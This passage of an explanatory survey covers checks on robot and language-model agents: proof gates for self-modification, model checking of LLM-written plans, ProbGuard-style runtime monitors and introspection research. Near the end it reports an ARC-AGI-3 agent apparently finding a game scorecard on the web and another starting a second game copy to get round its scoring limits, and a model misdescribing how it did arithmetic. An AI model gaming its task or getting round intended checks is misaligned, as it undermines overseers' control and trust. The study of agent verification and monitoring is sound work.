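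Most of the difficulties were practical. Each of the suggester's proofs has to include an internal copy of Botworld, a definition of what counts as a good outcome, and the machinery for trusting successors. The software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. The researchers also lacked a verified way for one program to run another that it receives as data, so they had to splice the suggester's code into the verifier's. Kumar estimated that finishing would take four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. That is a lot of work for an agent in a toy world, but the estimate suggests that the obstacle can be overcome.

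Agents may also be able to avoid the obstacle by reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct agents that reason this way, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected value keep their properties as they change. But an earlier system that used probabilities to avoid the obstacle still suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

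### Proofs about one change at a time

An agent that wants to change its executive can sometimes ask for a proof about that particular change instead of trusting future proofs. Amin (2026) proposes this in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* for programs that modify their own interpreter. Anyone or anything may suggest a modification, but it must come with a proof, which a small trusted program called a gate checks before the modification takes effect.

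In Amin's main example, the interpreter runs a Lisp-like language in which the first item in a list is normally a function. The expression (+ 1 2) gives 3, while (2 3 4) has no meaning because 2 is not a function. One modification makes a number at the start of a list multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this modification because the proof shows that every expression that worked before still gives the same result. The gate rejects another modification, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

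The rule for what counts as acceptable can also change, but only through a second gate one level up, so that no modification approves itself. This leaves open why anyone should trust the highest gate in use. Amin lists the theory of such repeated self-modification among the open problems.

For a robot's executive, the example's rule would be too strict. It would let the household robot add a recovery for a situation it previously couldn't handle, but not replace the spin with something gentler, because that changes what the robot already does. A better rule might be that no modification may allow a new way of spilling the tea. Amin's scheme allows other rules, as long as somebody can state them formally and the proposer can prove that the modification follows them.

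Other self-modifying systems rely on tests instead of proofs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that rewrites its own code, archives the versions it produces, and measures them on programming tasks. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a related system that also improves the program that scores the agents. It keeps the scoring program fixed during each phase, and replaces it only if a new one does better on trusted examples. Löb's theorem doesn't limit either system, because neither has to prove that its successor is safe. But a good score covers only the tested cases. For example, the Remote Agent's executive ran for over 300 hours of tests without the deadlock that stopped it in space.

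### How much of this matters for a robot

One objection to this line of work is that a checker can still prove many useful cases even though the general problem is undecidable. Engineers routinely verify programs despite Turing's and Rice's theorems. An agent doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs, because it chooses its own plans and modifications and can stick to ones that are easy to check. For example, it could divide all possible situations into a finite number of groups, and assume that the system can move from one group to another whenever any situation in the first could lead to any in the second. This gives a finite model that allows everything the system can do and possibly more, and a model checker can search it. The agent will sometimes reject a safe change because it can't find a proof, but that seems a minor drawback.

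This is a convincing reply to the halting problem. CIRCA takes much the same approach, since it never writes a plan that its checker couldn't handle in principle. But the Löbian obstacle can arise even with ordinary programs that are easy to analyse. It can block a successor whose code is short and plainly safe, if the only available argument for its safety is that it acts on correct proofs.

Whether an agent needs that argument depends on what it is building. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) contrasts a military drone with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Existing verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general is a different problem because it will come up with strategies that nobody listed in advance. An agent can't work out everything a smarter successor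 would do, so to approve one it has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons, and this is where Löb's theorem applies.

The household robot's executive is much more like the drone's. If the robot proposes to back up instead of spinning when it gets stuck, it can add the new rule to its executive model and rerun the model checker. The new rule requires no more reasoning power than the old one, so the robot doesn't need to trust anyone's future proofs. It would need that trust only if it replaced its planner or checker with a more powerful one, and a designer can leave those updates to the engineers.

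## When the executive is a language model

Suppose a designer replaces the household robot's executive with a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. When the robot gets stuck, a program describes the situation to the model in words, and the model replies with the next action, such as "wait", "back up" or "spin". No list of recoveries determines the reply, and it may depend on how somebody phrased a request an hour earlier.

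### The loop and the model inside it

Two things carry out the plan in such an agent. One is an ordinary program, usually a loop:

1. Combine the goal, the plan, the latest sensor readings and the history so far into one text, and send it to the language model.
2. Find the name of an action in the reply.
3. Check whether the agent has permission for this action. If it doesn't, add a refusal to the history and return to step 1.
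4. Run the action, and retry up to a set number of times if it fails.
5. Add the result to the history and return to step 1, unless the task is finished.

The other is the language model, which chooses the action on each pass.

An engineer can model the loop like any other executive, because its permissions and retry limits are in its source code. The language model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, are also an exact description in a sense, because they determine how likely each possible reply is. But they contain no readable rule such as "after two failures, spin". In general, the only way to find out how the model responds to a text is to run it on that text.

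*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes a way to model an agent run by a language model. The formal model's states record information such as the agent's memory and past tool calls, and its transitions are the agent's actions. The language model is treated as a non-deterministic oracle that may return any action at any time. The formal model therefore allows far more behavior than the language model would produce, so a plan that passes the check is safe as long as the loop and the surroundings are modeled correctly.

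For example, the loop might refuse the action "drive" while the gripper holds a cup without a lid. If the robot can only spin while driving, a checker can then prove that it never spins while holding an open cup, whatever the language model outputs. The search is also small. The checker treats the language model as an oracle that may return any action at any step, so it can ignore the history of earlier actions. With five possible actions, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different histories of 20 steps. If only four yes-or-no facts matter, such as "the gripper holds a cup", the checker needs to consider at most 16 states.

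Without the refusal, the check fails for every plan, because the oracle can make the robot drive with the open cup. The plan is only part of the language model's input, and the oracle's replies don't have to follow it. So this check can't help an agent choose between plans, and an engineer could just run it once before the robot leaves the factory. It also can't show that the tea will arrive, since the oracle may reply "wait" forever.

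A designer can give the loop more to check. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) points out that an agent whose steps each succeed 90% of the time completes a 30-step task only about 4% of the time. In the paper's agent, the language model writes a plan in which every step has a postcondition, and the loop tests this condition instead of accepting the model's report that the step is done. The simplest kind of test checks whether a named value now exists. Ordinary code can do this, but the test doesn't detect whether the value is wrong.

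Their prompts also explain to the language model how later parts of the program will use its output, which they call architectural self-awareness. This prose self-description covers the loop but not the model that receives it. Using a small language model, the agent answered five of 53 test questions in a single pass and seven when it had several rounds to improve its plans. This is weak evidence either way, because the main obstacles were unreliable web searches and poor use of tools.

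### Turning a generated plan into an automaton

An agent doesn't need to predict its language model if the model finishes its work before execution starts. In Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, the language model writes the whole plan as a program, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The check works as follows:

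1. Give the language model a task and a list of functions. Some functions read sensors, such as "is there a pedestrian?", and others act, such as "stop".
2. Parse the program it writes into a syntax tree, which records, for example, which commands are inside which loop.
3. Use a fixed rule for each keyword, such as "if" or "while", to turn its part of the tree into a small automaton, and join these automata together.
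4. Combine the result with a model of the surroundings in which any combination of sensor readings can follow any other.
5. Run a model checker. If the plan passes, the robot may execute it. Otherwise, return the counterexample.

Yang and colleagues asked for a program to turn a wheeled robot right at a junction. The program had to keep the robot from driving in the step after it saw a pedestrian. One program made the robot stop for a pedestrian and then drive on without looking again. The checker returned a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrives after the stop. Another program for the same task passed the check.

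In a second example, the robot has to fetch a backpack from a lounge and may ask for help only when both a person and the backpack are in the room. In the counterexample, which a tester could easily miss, somebody takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person to load a backpack that is no longer there.

This comes very close to a reflexive check. The rules for keywords are an exact model of how the interpreter runs a program, and the system applies them without human help and can refuse to run a plan that fails the check. But the executive model is very simple, treating each action as a single event that always completes. If "go to the lounge" starts navigation software that spins the robot when it gets stuck, the checker can't detect the spin because it happens inside that event. The approach also has a gap if the program calls the language model while it is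 running, for instance to decide what to do about a locked door.

Yang and colleagues propose saving computing time by verifying short plans once and then joining them. According to their theorem, the joined plan is safe if each part is safe and the step from one part to the next doesn't break a rule. This works for rules about successive steps, like the one about pedestrians, but not for every safety rule. For example, a rule might forbid the robot to drive after picking up an open cup until it has put the cup down. Suppose the robot picks up an open cup in plan A, and in plan B it checks that the route is clear and then drives. Each plan obeys the rule on its own, and so does the step from picking up the cup to checking the route. But if the robot runs A and then B, it drives with an open cup. The proof doesn't cover such cases because its analysis of the second plan's steps leaves out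 what happened before them. An agent that joins plans under rules like this one has to check the whole joined plan.

Yang and colleagues also used the checker to improve the language model, GPT-4o-mini, by training it further on 100 plans that had passed. On new driving tasks, the probability that a plan met the rules rose by over 50%, to nearly 100%. Adding one worked example to the prompt instead helped about as much on these tasks. On tasks for two other robots, the training raised the probability by 30% on average. A higher pass rate means that the agent discards fewer plans, but it doesn't make the plans that pass any safer. The rules also have to require some progress, because a plan that never moves the vehicle obeys the pedestrian rule.

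### Putting the language model in every state

If the language model has to keep choosing actions during execution, an agent can try to find out in advance what the model would choose. For a small enough task, the agent can do this by asking the model for an action in every situation. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that does this using a formal model of the environment. The tool describes the initial state to the language model in words, reads an action from the reply, and looks up which states can follow and how likely each is. It repeats this for every new state until no more appear. Each state then has exactly one action, so the result is a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the exact probability of a failure.

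One task is a frozen lake with 16 squares, four of which are holes. The agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. With four of the five language models, the agent falls into a hole with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained on the task by trial and error. With the fifth, the agent never falls in, but it can't reach the goal either, because it can reach only four states and even the shortest route covers seven squares. Like the CIRCA aircraft that stayed on the runway, it stays safe without achieving its goal. All five were small models that run on an ordinary computer, so these figures don't indicate how a leading model would do.

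Running the language model takes most of the computing time. In a stock-trading game, one model took 678 seconds for 691 states, or about a second each. Another model, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, took over four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake and had not finished the trading game after five hours.

Gross and colleagues built the tool to compare language models, but an agent could run it on its own model before acting and meet all four conditions. The chain is exact because it comes from the real language model, but this depends on two restrictions. First, language models normally generate words partly at random, so Gross and colleagues fix the random seed, which makes the same text always produce the same reply. The result holds only if the agent acts with that seed too. Second, the text given to the model describes only the current state, without any history.

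Most agents do include the history. If the robot has five actions, it has 5¹⁰ possible histories after ten steps, or nearly 10 million, and each produces a different text. At one second per text, the check would take 113 days.

### Estimating a Markov chain from logs

An agent that can't try every situation can still learn from what it did in the past. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that works in this way:

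1. Record a number of runs of the agent.
2. Reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen".
3. Count how often each combination of facts follows each other one, and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. During a new run, use the resulting Markov chain to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state.
5. If this probability is below a threshold, stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

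The counts are corrected for rare events. If the logs contain n visits to a state, c of which led to a particular next state, and k next states are possible, the estimated probability of that next state is (c + 1)/(n + k). Suppose the household robot got stuck with an open cup 20 times and never spun, though spinning was one of three things it could have done each time. The estimated probability of a spin is then 1/23, or about 4%, instead of zero. The correction works only if the designer has listed the spin as possible. Otherwise the estimate stays at zero, and the monitor fails to predict the spin, as would any model with an outdated list of recoveries.

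Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| What the monitor does | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent if safety is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent if safety is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent if safety is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest version prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but left about nine in ten tasks unfinished. Warnings seem a better compromise, although a warning is only more text for the language model, which can go ahead anyway.

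The probabilities are rough because Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. For the household tasks, they calculate that it would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs to get an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. They present the monitor as useful in practice and don't claim this guarantee for it.

They report false alarms only for a second set of tests, on a simulated self-driving system that contains no language model. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms. At 50% it raised them in 75% of the safe drives, and at 70% in all of them. The longest warning of a collision, nearly 39 seconds, came at the 70% threshold. That is little evidence of a good monitor, since one that raised the alarm at the start of every drive would give even longer warnings.

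Another problem is that a Markov chain's predictions depend only on the current state. Suppose the robot that waits the first time it gets stuck, backs up the second time and spins the third time got stuck three times on every logged trip, and the chain has a single state for "stuck". Each recovery then has an estimated probability of one third, so the chain predicts a spin a third of the time when the robot first gets stuck, although this never happens. It also gives a chance of about 30% (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) that the robot gets stuck three times without spinning, although it always spins the third time. An engineer can add the number of failures to the state for this robot, but nobody knows in advance which parts of the history matter for a language model.

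*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two tests of whether a chain fits an agent's logs. The first is to fit a second chain, in which the next step depends on the last two states, and check whether it describes the logs enough better to justify its extra parameters. The second is to compare how long successful runs take in the logs and in the original chain. The paper applies both tests to 15 sets of artificial logs from a process whose next step depends on the last two states. The first test rejected the original chain every time, and the second never did. A chain can therefore predict quite well when an agent will finish and still be wrong about the steps it takes on the way, which are what matter for the tea.

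In another trial, the researchers fitted Markov chains to half of the logs from seven kinds of agent and used them to predict the other half. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was never more than 5.3 percentage points off. But these logs were also artificial, generated by Markov chains with some noise added. The trial shows that the method can recover a chain when one produced the logs, but not whether real agents behave like Markov chains.

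Even with a perfectly fitting chain, ProbGuard would be better described as a runtime monitor that looks ahead than as a reflexive check. The chain describes the language model, the loop and the surroundings together, averaged over whatever the agent was doing in the logs. Two different plans that pass through the same state therefore get the same probability, even if the next step in one of them is to put a lid on the cup. To check a new plan, the agent would have to simulate it many times and learn a chain from those runs, which would bring back the weaknesses of sampling. It would also have to repeat this whenever someone changed the prompt or replaced the language model.

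### Asking the model what it will do

Asking the language model "What will you do if you get stuck while holding the cup?" would be much simpler. But the model could answer correctly from general information about how robots behave, so a correct answer doesn't show special self-knowledge. An experiment on self-prediction therefore needs a control, such as a second model given the same examples of the first one's behaviour. If the second model predicts the first equally well, asking the first model has no advantage over studying its logs.

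Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to answer questions about their own replies to short prompts, such as what the second character of a reply would be. Llama 3 70B answered correctly about itself nearly half the time, while GPT-4o, after training on the same record of Llama's behaviour, answered correctly about Llama roughly a third of the time. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as those with long replies.

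Later results are mixed. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a similar model's. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported a concept when none had been inserted, so its positive reports were informative.

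These experiments tested single answers, whereas a plan may need 50 choices in a row. Even if a model predicted each of its choices with 95% accuracy, and the errors were independent, it would get all 50 right only 8% of the time. Its prediction is also only prose, like the household robot's note about its executive. And if the loop adds the prediction to the history, the added text can change the choices the model was trying to predict.

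An agent can usually learn more by putting the language model in the situation than by asking the model about it. The agent can write the text that the model would receive after getting stuck, run the model on it a hundred times, and count how many runs spin. This has the usual limits of sampling, but it measures the model's choices without relying on introspection.

### An agent that tests its plans in a program it wrote

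*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a language-model agent that plans with a formal model of the game it is playing, not of itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by playing. The agent writes its current theory of the game as a Python program. A separate verifier program checks that the theory reproduces all of the agent's observations so far, and the agent has to correct and simplify the theory as new observations arrive.

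The agent can pass its plan to a plan executor, which simulates the plan in the Python program and makes the same moves in the real game. After each move, the executor compares the predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference. The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and eight with the earlier GPT-5.4. Rodionov could not test it on the private games, which would better show whether the method generalises. Newer models have since scored higher on the benchmark, but the design matters more than the score for checking plans.

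The Python program models the game but not the agent playing it. In one run with GPT-5.4, the agent sent a reset before making any move on a new level, which restarted the whole game. The agent had no instructions to use the reset. A perfect model of the game would have predicted the effect of a reset, but not that the agent would send one.

The agent can also bypass the plan executor, because it has direct access to the game. Its prompt includes instructions to use the executor as early as possible and to treat any difference as an error that it must fix first, but nothing enforces them. In Rodionov's earlier test setups, the agents were supposed to learn only from playing the game, but one appears to have found a scorecard for its game on the web, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without using up its score. Rodionov then blocked second copies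 of the game and removed the agent's general internet access. Similarly, a plan check binds the agent only if every action has to pass through it.

If every move went through the executor, the agent would be much easier to predict. While a plan was running, the language model would make no choices, and the executor could only make the next move in the plan or stop. The executor would be about as simple as CIRCA's loop, and an engineer could model it in a few lines. Simulating the game together with this small model could then count as a reflexive check.

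A robot could use the same design, but its model would have to include what happens after a stop. Stopping is harmless in a turn-based game, but a robot that stops in a doorway may block it, and an aircraft can't stop at all. The games are also deterministic, so a single simulated run covers everything that can happen in them. A living room is less predictable, and the first observation that differs from the prediction may be of a child who has just walked in.

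### Reading an executive model out of the network

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. If they could translate a language model's way of choosing actions into readable rules, an agent could check its plans against those rules as it would against any other executive model.

Replacing a network with a simpler model that can be checked has worked for much smaller networks. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate networks that play simple games, and proved that one of these trees never loses a toy version of Pong. A decision tree is a list of nested yes-or-no questions, which makes it easy to check. The tree then plays in place of the network, so the proof holds even if the two sometimes disagree. But this method depends on the game's whole state fitting into a few numbers.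 A language model's input can be any text, and a tree that replaced the model would lose most of the abilities the designer chose it for.

For large models, the evidence is more limited. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. When it adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. Asked how it did the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. This mismatch is a good reason not to use a model's account of itself as an executive model, and it suggests that interpretability can sometimes correct that account.

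But each trace explains one answer to one text, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts they tried. An executive model also has to cover situations that haven't happened yet. A trace of how the language model chose "wait" once doesn't rule out it choosing "spin" later, when the history is longer and somebody has asked the robot to hurry.

An agent might not need the whole set of rules. For the tea, it would be enough to know that the language model never chooses to drive while the robot is holding an open cup. To prove this from the weights, a researcher would have to cover every text the loop could produce, and nobody appears to have done anything comparable for a large language model. A designer who wants the guarantee today can add a few lines of code to the loop to block the action.
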